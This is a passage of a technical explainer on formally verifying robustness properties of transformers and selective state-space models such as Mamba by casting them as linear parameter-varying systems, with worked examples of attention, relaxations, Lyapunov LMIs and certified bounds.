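# Verifying Safety Properties of Transformers as Conditionally Linear Systems

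## Transformers and what it means to verify one

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and mixes information between them through an operation called attention. Large language models and many vision systems are built on transformers. Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing the network cannot do.

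Attention makes transformers hard to verify, but its structure might help. An attention layer computes weighted averages of its tokens, so it is a linear map for any fixed choice of the weights. Control engineers have methods for systems that are linear for each value of a varying parameter, which they call linear parameter-varying (LPV) systems. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) already uses an LPV form of attention, though to study memory rather than safety. One could try to verify a transformer by treating the attention weights as the parameter and proving a property for every set of weights that the inputs in question can produce. Nobody appears to have published such a proof for a whole trained transformer, though researchers have tested parts of the idea separately.

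### One transformer block

The network first turns each of its $n$ tokens into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding, and then sends the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ through a stack of blocks. The blocks share one design and differ only in their learned numbers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has 12 blocks, width $d = 768$ and $H = 12$ attention heads in each block. Its design is "pre-normalization": a block rescales the vectors before it feeds them to the attention heads. This step, layer normalization, subtracts from each vector its own mean, divides by its own standard deviation, and applies a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$ entry by entry:

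$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \delta}} + b$$

The tiny constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Write $z_i = \mathrm{LN}_1(x_i)$ for the normalized tokens. Each head multiplies every $z_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q z_i$, a key $k_i = W_K z_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V z_i$. (Real models often add constant terms here, which change nothing essential.) The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ give a score, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

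$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query vector, 64 in GPT-2 small. The matrix of weights $a_{ij}$ is the attention pattern, and its row $i$ records how much token $i$ reads from each token. In a language model like GPT-2 a token reads only from itself and from earlier tokens, so the other weights are zero. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix:

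$$y_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Finally the block adds the outputs of all its heads to the original vector, which is the residual addition, and does the same with the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} y_i^{(h)}, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x_i'))$$

The MLP processes each token separately. It applies a linear map, then a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, then a second linear map.

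One row of attention is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a token has the query (1, 2, 0, 1) and reads from three tokens, each with a single number as its value for simplicity. Since $d_k = 4$, the scores are the dot products divided by 2.

| Token | Key | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
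| 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.734 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2 | −0.180 |

The weighted sum is 1.219. With the weights fixed at these values, the sum is $0.665\,v_1 + 0.245\,v_2 + 0.090\,v_3$, which is linear in the value vectors $v_i$ and therefore in the normalized tokens. The layer normalization and the MLP are still nonlinear, so fixing the weights does not make the whole block linear.

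### Inputs and specifications

"Correct" is hard to define for a neural network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier. Defining mathematically which pictures show a dog would be extremely hard, and anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Verification therefore usually deals with narrower properties, above all robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer.

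A verification problem has a network $f$, a set of admissible inputs, and a specification, which is the property to prove. The specification usually bounds a linear function of the output, $\varphi(x) = c \cdot f(x)$. For a classifier that should answer "positive", $\varphi$ can be the output for "negative" minus the output for "positive", and the specification requires $\varphi$ to stay below zero. With more classes, there is one such condition for each incorrect class. It is harder to decide what to prove about a language model, but the problem has the same form.

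The value of a proof depends on the choice of admissible set. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers. It allows the embedding of each chosen word in a sentence to be replaced by any vector in a ball of radius $\rho$ around it, called the perturbation radius, while the other words stay fixed. Most vectors in such a ball correspond to no word. If the ball contains the embeddings of a word's synonyms, a proof for the ball also covers those substitutions. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives this as a practical reason to look for the largest radius that can be certified. But the proof must also hold for the vectors that correspond to no word, so verification can fail even when every real substitution is harmless.

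For images, the usual set is a box, in which each pixel value may move up or down by some small amount, independently of the others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a vision transformer benchmark of this kind, used in the yearly competition for verification tools. The benchmark's boxes allow each pixel value to change by up to 1/255, a single step on the usual 8-bit scale.

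A list of word substitutions is closer to what people care about in text, but the number of combinations makes it hard to check. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives an efficient way to compute the exact worst case over all combinations for a single attention head. That result does not extend to a stack of blocks, where the inputs to later heads are the outputs of earlier ones rather than options from a list.

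Another compromise is to verify a box built from a list of inputs. The competition's safeNLP benchmark takes a sentence, generates rewordings that keep its meaning, and uses the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The network being verified is a small two-layer classifier. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the embeddings, so the embedding of a rewording that wasn't generated may fall outside the box.

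### Proof, testing and soundness

A verifier checks a property and returns "holds", "fails" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines soundness and completeness for verifiers. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if it returns "holds" whenever the property holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete.

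The second program resembles testing that searches for an input that breaks the specification and declares the property true if it finds none. Szász and colleagues point out that this method is complete but not sound. It always declares a true property true, because there is no bad input to find, but it may also declare a false property true, because the search may miss a bad input it never tried.

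The vision transformer benchmark shows that a network can pass strong tests on many inputs where a verifier may still fail to prove it safe. Its designers ran a strong attack on each image, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. They removed the images where the attack succeeded and those where a basic verifier could easily find a proof. That left 200 problems on two networks of two and three layers, with roughly 70,000 parameters each. Both networks use batch normalization instead of layer normalization, which makes them easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the competition, proved 123 of the 200 and found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the other 77.

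Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. They may be correct, but on two other benchmarks ACT incurred ten penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. This benchmark had almost no way to expose a wrong proof, because its designers had already removed every image with a known counterexample. This is a general weakness in how researchers evaluate verifiers. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that benchmark designers usually treat a problem as robust when no tool finds a counterexample, which assumes the tools are sound. They instead built problems whose answers follow from a mathematical argument, and in doing so found an implementation bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers. The competition now also includes a benchmark with deliberately hidden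 counterexamples, which can expose a false proof directly.

Even a correct proof usually assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers round, so the result depends on the order of operations. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluated from left to right gives 0, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such effects to behave differently on different hardware, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the behavior of the deployed version. Those networks were malicious by design, so they are little evidence of how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. Still, "proved" should be read as "proved for the mathematical function" unless the verifier also accounts for how the machine does the arithmetic.

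### Certificates and gaps

Exact verification is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no efficient algorithm is known that solves every case. Most verifiers for transformers therefore give up completeness. They compute a certificate, a number that $\varphi$ cannot exceed for any admissible input, and check whether it satisfies the specification. They usually get this number by solving a relaxation, an easier problem whose admissible set contains the original one. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, so the bound stays valid. The gap is the difference between the certificate and the true maximum.

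A one-variable example shows how much the choice of relaxation matters. Let $\varphi(x) = x(1-x)$, and let the admissible inputs be those within a radius $\rho$ of the original input, 0.3. The specification $\varphi(x) \le 0.3$ holds for every $x$, because $\varphi$ never exceeds 0.25.

One relaxation ignores the fact that the two factors depend on the same $x$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the first factor lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the second between 0.6 and 0.8, so the relaxation bounds their product by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. No single $x$ makes both factors this large. The bound is a valid certificate, but it is above 0.3, so the verifier cannot prove the specification even though it is true. Liu and colleagues call such a case a false alarm.

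A better relaxation replaces the curve with its tangent at 0.3, the line $0.21 + 0.4(x - 0.3)$. The curve bends downward everywhere, so it never rises above this line. For $\rho = 0.1$, the tangent gives a certificate of 0.25, which proves the specification.

The relative gap is the gap divided by the range over which the output can actually vary. It helps in comparing certificates across problems.

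| Radius $\rho$ | True maximum | Separate factors | Relative gap | Tangent | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2400 | 0.3200 | 1.000 | 0.2500 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.2275 | 0.2625 | 0.875 | 0.2300 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.2139 | 0.2201 | 0.775 | 0.2140 | 0.013 |

The gap between each certificate and the true value shrinks to zero with the radius. For the separate-factor certificate, however, the gap relative to the change the perturbation can cause settles at 0.75. Ataei calls such a certificate first-order because its gap shrinks in proportion to $\rho$. The tangent certificate's gap is exactly $\rho^2$, which makes it second-order, and its relative gap goes to zero. The tangent certificate also proves the specification up to a radius of 0.225, while the separate factors prove it only up to about 0.083.

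### The product inside attention

Attention contains the same kind of product. A head's output multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. If the second token's score in the worked row rises from 1 to 2 and its value from 3 to 4, the output becomes 2.215. With the old weights, it would have been 1.464. Most of the change occurs because the weights shift, which a linear model that keeps the old attention pattern leaves out.

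A second product occurs earlier, in the score, where a query multiplies a key. Shi and colleagues called this kind of multiplication "cross-nonlinearity" and identified it as one of the differences between transformers and the networks that earlier verifiers could handle. Ataei has since shown that this product, not the softmax, makes the exact worst case of a single head NP-hard to compute when tokens vary within boxes. The weights and values also make verification difficult. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the tightest bound possible when only the interval of each score is known. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores vary with one another and with the values.

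Existing verifiers mostly use bound propagation, which bounds these operations one after another. The LPV approach would instead fix the attention pattern, which turns the product of weights and values into a linear map, and then repeat the argument for every pattern the admissible inputs can produce. The question is whether such proofs can be valid for the real network, feasible to compute, and tight enough to establish anything a simpler bound would not.

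## Linear parameter-varying systems and how control theory proves things about them

A wind turbine responds to its controls differently in a breeze than in a gale, but a linear model may describe it well at any one wind speed. Control engineers use LPV systems for machines like this. In discrete time, such a system updates a state vector $x$ with an input $u$ according to

$$x(k+1) = A(p(k))\,x(k) + B(p(k))\,u(k), \qquad p(k) \in \mathcal{S}$$

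Here $k$ counts steps, $p(k)$ is the scheduling variable (the wind speed, for the turbine), and $\mathcal{S}$ is the scheduling set. For a fixed sequence of scheduling values, the state at every later step is a linear function of the initial state and the inputs. Nobody knows the sequence in advance, so a proof has to hold for every sequence of values in $\mathcal{S}$.

If $A$ and $B$ never change, the system is time-invariant, and the eigenvalues of $A$ determine whether it is stable. With no input, the state converges to zero from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of $A$ (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1.

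An LPV system also differs from a linearization, which replaces a nonlinear system with its tangent at one point. For example, the system $x(k+1) = x(k)(1 - x(k))$ repeatedly applies the function from the previous section. Its tangent at $x = 0.3$ has slope 0.4 and is exact only at that point. The LPV form sets $p(k) = 1 - x(k)$ and writes $x(k+1) = p(k)\,x(k)$, which is exact everywhere. Freezing $p$ at 0.7, its value at $x = 0.3$, gives the right output there but the wrong response to a small change in $x$ (a slope of 0.7 instead of 0.4), because $p$ also changes with $x$.

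This last system is quasi-LPV, which means its scheduling variable depends on the state or the input. The wind speed, by contrast, comes from outside the turbine. Attention would be quasi-LPV because the tokens determine the attention pattern.

### Embedding and what it costs

To prove something about a quasi-LPV system, engineers usually ignore what determines $p$ and let it take any value in $\mathcal{S}$ at any step. This is called embedding. Every trajectory of the nonlinear system is also a trajectory of the LPV system, so any property that holds for all LPV trajectories also holds for the nonlinear system. But the LPV system has extra trajectories, which *Affine Linear Parameter-Varying Embedding of Nonlinear Models with Improved Accuracy* (2020) identifies as the source of conservatism in LPV models.

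In the example, embedding is equivalent to the separate-factor relaxation from the previous section, so it has the same first-order gap. For $x$ between 0.2 and 0.4, the next state lies between 0.16 and 0.24, but the embedding allows values from 0.12 to 0.32.

A nonlinear system has many embeddings. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ can be written as $p\,x_2$ with $p = x_1$ or as $p\,x_1$ with $p = x_2$, and a proof may succeed with one choice and fail with the other. More scheduling variables can describe the system more accurately, but they make the proof take more computation. *Linear Parameter-Varying Embedding of Nonlinear Models with Reduced Conservativeness* (Sadeghzadeh and Tóth, 2020) handles this trade-off by fitting polynomials to the nonlinear terms and using principal component analysis to summarize the leftover errors in a few extra scheduling variables. A proof for the original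 system still has to bound any error that this summary omits.

### Checking corners instead of a continuum

A scheduling set usually has infinitely many members, so a proof needs some way to deal with all of them at once. The standard way applies when every $A(p)$ is a weighted average of a finite list of matrices:

$$A(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i A_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

These averages form a polytope whose vertices are the listed matrices. If $A$ depends on $p$ in a more complicated way, one must first find a polytope that contains every $A(p)$.

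Some recent control models have this form by construction. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (Mulagaleti and Bemporad, 2026) computes $p$ from the state and the input with a small neural network followed by a softmax. One row of attention also takes an average with softmax weights, but of value vectors rather than matrices. Whatever the neural network computes, the next state is a weighted average of the $N$ states that the vertex matrices would produce, so Mulagaleti and Bemporad can guarantee stability without analyzing the network.

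To prove that an LPV system is stable, one looks for a measure of the state's size that shrinks at every step. The usual candidate is a quadratic Lyapunov function, $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where $P$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix, so that $V$ is positive except at zero. Its level sets are ellipsoids. The same $P$ has to work for every scheduling value:

$$V(A(p)x) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \neq 0 \text{ and every } p \in \mathcal{S}$$

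If the input is zero, $V$ then decreases at every step however $p$ changes, even abruptly, and when $p$ ranges over a polytope, this makes the state converge to zero.

It suffices to check the vertices because $V$ is convex. The vector $A(p)x$ is a weighted average of the vectors $A_i x$, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of its values:

$$V(A(p)x) \le \sum_i p_i V(A_i x) < V(x)$$

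The last step uses only the $N$ vertex conditions, which in matrix form are

$$P \succ 0, \qquad P - A_i^\top P A_i \succ 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N$$

The symbol $\succ 0$ means "is positive definite", and $\succeq 0$ means "is positive semidefinite". Because the matrices $A_i$ are known, the conditions are linear in the unknown entries of $P$. They are called linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), and convex optimization software can search for a $P$ that satisfies them. The software works in floating point, so a rigorous proof also requires rechecking the inequalities for the returned $P$.

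Mulagaleti and Bemporad use a polytope of states instead of an ellipsoid, and look for one that the controller can keep the state inside. They check each vertex matrix at each corner of the polytope, so 5 matrices and 8 corners would give 40 combinations.

### A bound on the gain

Verification usually needs a number as well as stability. Add an output $y = C(p)x + D(p)u$ and suppose that some $P \succ 0$ and $\gamma$ satisfy, for every state, input and scheduling value,

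$$V(x(k+1)) - V(x(k)) + |y(k)|^2 - \gamma^2 |u(k)|^2 \le 0$$

Sum this over all steps, starting from $x(0) = 0$. The $V$ terms cancel except for the last, which is not negative, so

$$\sum_k |y(k)|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_k |u(k)|^2$$

The gain from input to output is at most $\gamma$. By convexity, it is again enough to check the condition at the vertices, provided that $p$ averages all four matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ with the same weights. Each vertex gives one LMI in $P$ and $\gamma^2$, and the software can minimize $\gamma^2$.

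For a case small enough to check by hand, let $x(k+1) = p(k)\,x(k) + u(k)$ and $y = x$, with $p$ anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Try $P = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$. At the vertex $p = 0.5$, the left side of the condition is

$$2(0.5x + u)^2 - 2x^2 + x^2 - 4u^2 = -0.5\,(x - 2u)^2$$

which is never positive. At $p = -0.5$ it is $-0.5\,(x + 2u)^2$. The gain is therefore at most 2. No smaller bound is possible, because with $p$ held at 0.5 and a constant input of 1, the state approaches 2.

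A bound on the gain limits the size of the output relative to the input in a single run. Robustness depends on how much the output changes between two runs with different inputs, which in a quasi-LPV system generally also have different scheduling values. For example, suppose $y = p\,u$, where $p$ is 0 for $u < 1$ and 1 otherwise. The gain is 1, but an arbitrarily small change in the input near $u = 1$ can change the output by 1. A bound on the incremental gain is needed to rule this out.

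### Stable matrices that are unstable together

One might hope to avoid the search for a common $P$ by checking that the system is stable at each fixed scheduling value. That is not enough. Consider

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = A_1^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both have spectral radius 0.5. If $A_1$ acts 20 times on the state (0, 1), the result is about (0.00008, 0.000001). But if the two matrices alternate, the first two steps take (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) and then to (1, 4.25). The product is

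$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

with spectral radius about 4.49. After 20 alternating steps the state is more than three million times as large as at the start. Each matrix stretches the state in the direction that the other one stretches most.

This pair has no common quadratic Lyapunov function, since one would rule out such growth. The pair also shows that the vertex argument fails for eigenvalues. The average of $A_1$ and $A_2$ has an eigenvalue of 1.5, so a system can be stable at both vertices but unstable when $p$ stays at the midpoint.

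Now suppose the system uses $A_1$ when the first entry of the state is at least as large as the second in absolute value, and $A_2$ otherwise. Every trajectory of this system goes to zero. If the two entries have the same sign, the rule selects the same matrix at every later step, and applying either matrix repeatedly drives the state to zero. As long as the entries have opposite signs, each step at least halves both of them. The embedding discards the rule and lets the matrices alternate freely, which makes the system unstable, so no computation on the embedded system can prove that the original is stable.

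*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) gives an exact test for whether two modes of a controlled system share a quadratic Lyapunov function. It notes that the system may be stable even when they share none, because the state determines which mode is active.

### A finite chain of layers

A network with a fixed number of layers can't diverge, because it has no infinite future. The useful question is how large the output can be after the last layer. Different layers also have different matrices and sometimes different widths, so there is little reason to impose one $P$ on all of them. Let layer $k$ compute $x_{k+1} = A_k(p_k)\,x_k$ for $k = 0, \dots, L-1$, with vertex matrices $A_{k,i}$, and give each layer boundary its own positive semidefinite matrix $P_k$. For a specification about $c \cdot x_L$, set $P_L = c\,c^\top$ and require

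$$P_k - A_{k,i}^\top P_{k+1} A_{k,i} \succeq 0 \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } i, \qquad \tau I - P_0 \succeq 0$$

The vertex argument now applies to one layer at a time. It gives $x_{k+1}^\top P_{k+1} x_{k+1} \le x_k^\top P_k x_k$, and following this from the last layer back to the first gives

$$(c \cdot x_L)^2 \le \tau\, |x_0|^2$$

All the unknown matrices and $\tau$ enter linearly, so minimizing $\tau$ is a single convex problem. A layer may amplify its input if the matrix before it is large enough to account for this. One can include constant terms by appending to the state an entry that always equals 1.

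The matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, which have no common Lyapunov function, cause no trouble here. Take two layers that may each use any average of the two, and let $c = (1, 0)$. The middle matrix

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.474 & 0.947 \\ 0.947 & 4.013 \end{pmatrix}$$

satisfies the inequalities with $\tau = 19.07$ and proves that $|c \cdot x_2| \le 4.37\,|x_0|$. The true worst case, with $A_2$ in the first layer and $A_1$ in the second, is also 4.37 to two decimals. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer would have given 4.49. Longer chains need not come out this tight, since each $P_k$ has to cover all later scheduling choices with one ellipsoid.

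### Mamba in LPV form

Selective state-space models are the natural place to test these tools on neural networks, because they are LPV by design. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023 as an alternative to the transformer. Mamba carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next instead of using attention over all earlier tokens. *Geometric SSM* (2025) writes the update as a linear system whose matrices depend on the current input. For each token, the model computes a timescale $\Delta_t$, which controls how fast the state changes, and vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$, which control what enters the state and what the layer reads out. The scheduling variable therefore depends on the token and not on the state.

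For a single number $h_t$ in the state, with a learned decay rate $\lambda > 0$, the update is

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\,c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}, \quad c_t = \frac{B_t u_t}{\lambda}$$

where $u_t$ is the input. A small timescale makes $a_t$ close to 1 and preserves the old state, while a large one mostly replaces it with $c_t$. Since $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1, the new state is a weighted average. If $|c_t|$ never exceeds $M$ and the state starts within $M$ of zero, it stays there at every length. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, checked this argument by computer in the proof assistant Isabelle.

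The proof depends on using the same $a_t$ in both coefficients. A verifier that bounds the coefficients separately would combine the slowest decay with the largest input, though no timescale produces both. On a small trained model, Humphries and Midgley found that this mistake made the bound on the state about 95 times larger. So the choice of scheduling variable can decide whether a bound is useful, even when the system is LPV by design.

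In *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (ICML 2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues warn that switching between individually stable matrices can produce unbounded trajectories. Mamba's state update avoids this danger because its transition matrices all have the form $e^{\Delta A}$ with the same $A$. The product of two such matrices is $e^{(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)A}$, so unlike $A_1$ and $A_2$ above, they can't undo each other's decay. Changing the timescale $\Delta$ only changes how long the same continuous system runs between tokens. Cao and colleagues use this view to prove that bounded inputs give bounded outputs. For LPV systems in general, they use conditions for a common quadratic Lyapunov function instead.

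*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) gives an earlier stability proof that also relies on the form of $A$, which the code stores so that its diagonal entries are always negative. According to Humphries and Midgley, the proof holds the timescale, $B_t$ and $C_t$ at their original values. Since a changed input also changes these quantities, the proof leaves out part of its effect.

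### Training a model toward an LMI

*Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (Zubić and Scaramuzza, 2025) applies the LMI approach to selective models more directly. It works in continuous time and separates the signal that selects the matrices from the signal that drives the state. In Mamba both signals are the same token, so treating them as separate is an embedding, and a condition that holds for every pair of signals also holds when they coincide.

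Their main stability theorem has three assumptions. A matrix $Q(t)$ must stay between two positive multiples of the identity, the input matrix $B$ must have bounded size, and for some $\delta > 0$ every selection value must satisfy

$$\dot{Q} + QA + A^\top Q \preceq -2\delta Q$$

This is the common Lyapunov condition in continuous time, except that $Q$ may change gradually. Under the theorem's assumptions, the effect of the initial state decays exponentially, and a bounded input can add only a bounded amount to the state. Mamba's fixed diagonal $A$ satisfies the third assumption with $Q = I$ and $\delta$ equal to the slowest decay rate.

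Passivity is a more demanding property. A passive system never releases more energy than its input has supplied, where the supply is the product of input and output. Zubić and Scaramuzza show that if one quadratic energy function proves this for every selection signal, then an LMI with a block of zeros on its diagonal must hold at every selection value. This inequality can hold only if the blocks beside the zeros are also zero, which here means $QB = C^\top$. In Mamba, separate learned matrices produce $B$ and $C$ from the token, and ordinary training does not enforce this equation.

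Zubić and Scaramuzza do not claim that trained models do. They derive a discrete version of the LMI and use it as a training penalty. This version includes Mamba's direct path from input to output and has no block of zeros. At each token, the penalty is the largest eigenvalue of the LMI's matrix if that eigenvalue is positive, and zero otherwise. They trained a forecasting model with a Mamba branch on seven datasets and four forecast lengths. The penalty reduced the average violation by 92%, from 0.0358 to 0.0029, with almost no change in forecasting error.

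But the largest eigenvalue only fell from 2.60 to 1.90, and a certificate requires it to be zero or less at every token the admissible inputs can produce, which a low average over sampled tokens does not establish. When Zubić and Scaramuzza corrupted the test inputs, the penalty again reduced the average violation, by about 78%, but the forecasting error was 0.70809 with the penalty and 0.70808 without it. They suggest that the rest of the network absorbs much of the disturbance, so improving the Mamba branch has little effect on the forecast.

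### How far apart two runs can drift

For robustness, the relevant theorem bounds the difference between a run on the original input and a run on a changed one. Cao and colleagues prove a bound with two terms that grows linearly with the length of the sequence. According to Humphries and Midgley, it covers one layer without normalization, for inputs in a known bounded set. It assumes that the timescale changes at a limited rate with the input, that the whole state shares one timescale at each step, and that the continuous system decays according to

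$$\|e^{\sigma A}\| \le M_A e^{-\alpha \sigma} \quad \text{for every elapsed time } \sigma \ge 0$$

Cao and colleagues also give algorithms for extracting the constants from trained weights. For a diagonal $A$, $\alpha$ is the slowest decay rate. The bound also depends on the size of $A$, which is the fastest decay rate. In one of Humphries and Midgley's models, the slowest rate was 0.912 and the fastest was 17.14. A bound for the whole state has to combine these two extremes, so they treat each number in the state separately.

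The linear growth comes from the timescale. Write $\tilde h_t$, $\tilde a_t$ and $\tilde c_t$ for the changed run. The difference $e_t = h_t - \tilde h_t$ then satisfies

$$e_t = a_t e_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)(c_t - \tilde c_t) + (a_t - \tilde a_t)(\tilde h_{t-1} - \tilde c_t)$$

If we know only that the timescales differ by at most a fixed amount, the last term can add the same error at every step. When the timescale is tiny, $a_t$ is close to 1, so old errors hardly fade and the bound grows with every token. A positive lower limit on the timescale caps the bound, but the cap is inversely proportional to that limit. Mamba computes its timescale with the softplus function, $\log(1 + e^z)$, which can come arbitrarily close to zero. For one trained model, the best lower limit Humphries and Midgley could prove was about $10^{-21}$.

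Their solution is to measure the change in the timescale as a ratio. If the two timescales differ by at most a factor $e^r$, then

$$|a_t - \tilde a_t| \le (e^r - 1)(1 - a_t)$$

Each step's new error now carries the same weight $1 - a_t$ as its new input. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference between $c_t$ and $\tilde c_t$, and let $M$ bound $|\tilde c_t|$. Then

$$|e_t| \le a_t |e_{t-1}| + (1 - a_t)\,E, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(e^r - 1)$$

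So the new difference is at most a weighted average of the old difference and $E$. Two runs from the same start therefore never differ by more than $E$, however long they are. Humphries and Midgley also construct runs whose difference comes arbitrarily close to $\eta + 2M\tanh(r/2)$. For small $r$, this shows that $E$ is at most about twice the true worst case.

A whole Mamba block also has a layer normalization, several linear maps, a convolution and a gate that multiplies the output. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives this mixture as one reason stability is hard to prove for a controller that uses Mamba for its predictions, and leaves the full analysis to future work. Humphries and Midgley extended their bound to single blocks of two small models they had trained on one day of stock market order data. One model restricts the timescale to between 0.001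 and 0.1, and the other uses softplus. They compared the result with an additive bound of the same form as Cao and colleagues'. Each number below is the certified change in the block's output per unit change in its normalized input.

| Timescale | Block | Ratio bound, any length | Additive bound, 5,000 steps, no lower limit | Additive bound, any length, with proved lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
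| Restricted | 1 | $9.34 \times 10^6$ | $5.04 \times 10^9$ | $2.16 \times 10^8$ |
| Restricted | 2 | $6.08 \times 10^6$ | $3.27 \times 10^9$ | $1.37 \times 10^8$ |
| Softplus | 1 | $1.85 \times 10^7$ | $3.59 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.93 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Softplus | 2 | $1.46 \times 10^7$ | $2.87 \times 10^{11}$ | $4.11 \times 10^{22}$ |

The ratio bound is much tighter than the additive one on long sequences, but it is still 300,000 to 3 million times the largest change that gradient attacks could produce, which is far too large to be useful. The LPV part of the block accounts for only some of this gap. Humphries and Midgley compared the certified change after each stage with the change that random perturbations caused. The state update multiplied the ratio of certified to observed change by 18 to 39, while the gate and the output projection together multiplied it by 98 to 147. The certified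 change combines the worst cases of all the stages, which a single input rarely produces together.

Much of the looseness also comes from covering every possible input to the block at once. Humphries and Midgley computed a second bound that covers only small changes around the inputs they had attacked. For changes of up to 0.0001 in each normalized entry, this bound was at most 12.7 times what the attacks achieved.

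## What has to be fixed before a transformer is linear

With its attention weights fixed, an attention layer is a linear map, so a single matrix can describe it. To find this matrix, stack the $n$ token vectors into one long vector $x$ with $nd$ entries, and leave out normalization for now. Write $\Pi_h$ for the attention pattern of head $h$, with entries $a_{ij}$, and $W_h = W_O W_V$ for the product of the head's output and value matrices. Token $i$ receives $a_{ij} W_h x_j$ from token $j$. The matrix for the whole head therefore has the block $a_{ij} W_h$ in block row $i$ and block column $j$, which makes it the Kronecker product of the pattern and $W_h$:

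$$\Pi_h \otimes W_h = \begin{pmatrix} a_{11} W_h & \cdots & a_{1n} W_h \\ \vdots & & \vdots \\ a_{n1} W_h & \cdots & a_{nn} W_h \end{pmatrix}$$

The heads' outputs add up, and the residual addition contributes the identity, so the layer computes

$$x' = \Big( I + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pi_h \otimes W_h \Big)\, x$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used this form to reverse-engineer small transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. The attention pattern determines which tokens a head moves information from, and $W_h$ separately determines what information it moves.

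For a small example, take one head and two tokens with two entries each:

$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Pi \otimes W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 1.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the tokens are (1, 2) and (3, 1), the head outputs (2, 2) and (1.4, 4.4), and the residual connection adds these to the tokens, giving (3, 4) and (4.4, 5.4).

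Each entry of the layer's matrix is a constant plus a weighted sum of attention weights. The vertex argument from control theory requires this form of dependence, so attention on its own fits the LPV form well.

### Normalization and the perceptron

Layer normalization breaks the linearity in only one place. Subtracting the mean is a linear map $M$, and multiplying by the learned gains is a diagonal matrix $G$. Only the division by the standard deviation is nonlinear:

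$$\mathrm{LN}(x_i) = r_i\, G M x_i + b, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x_i) + \delta}}$$

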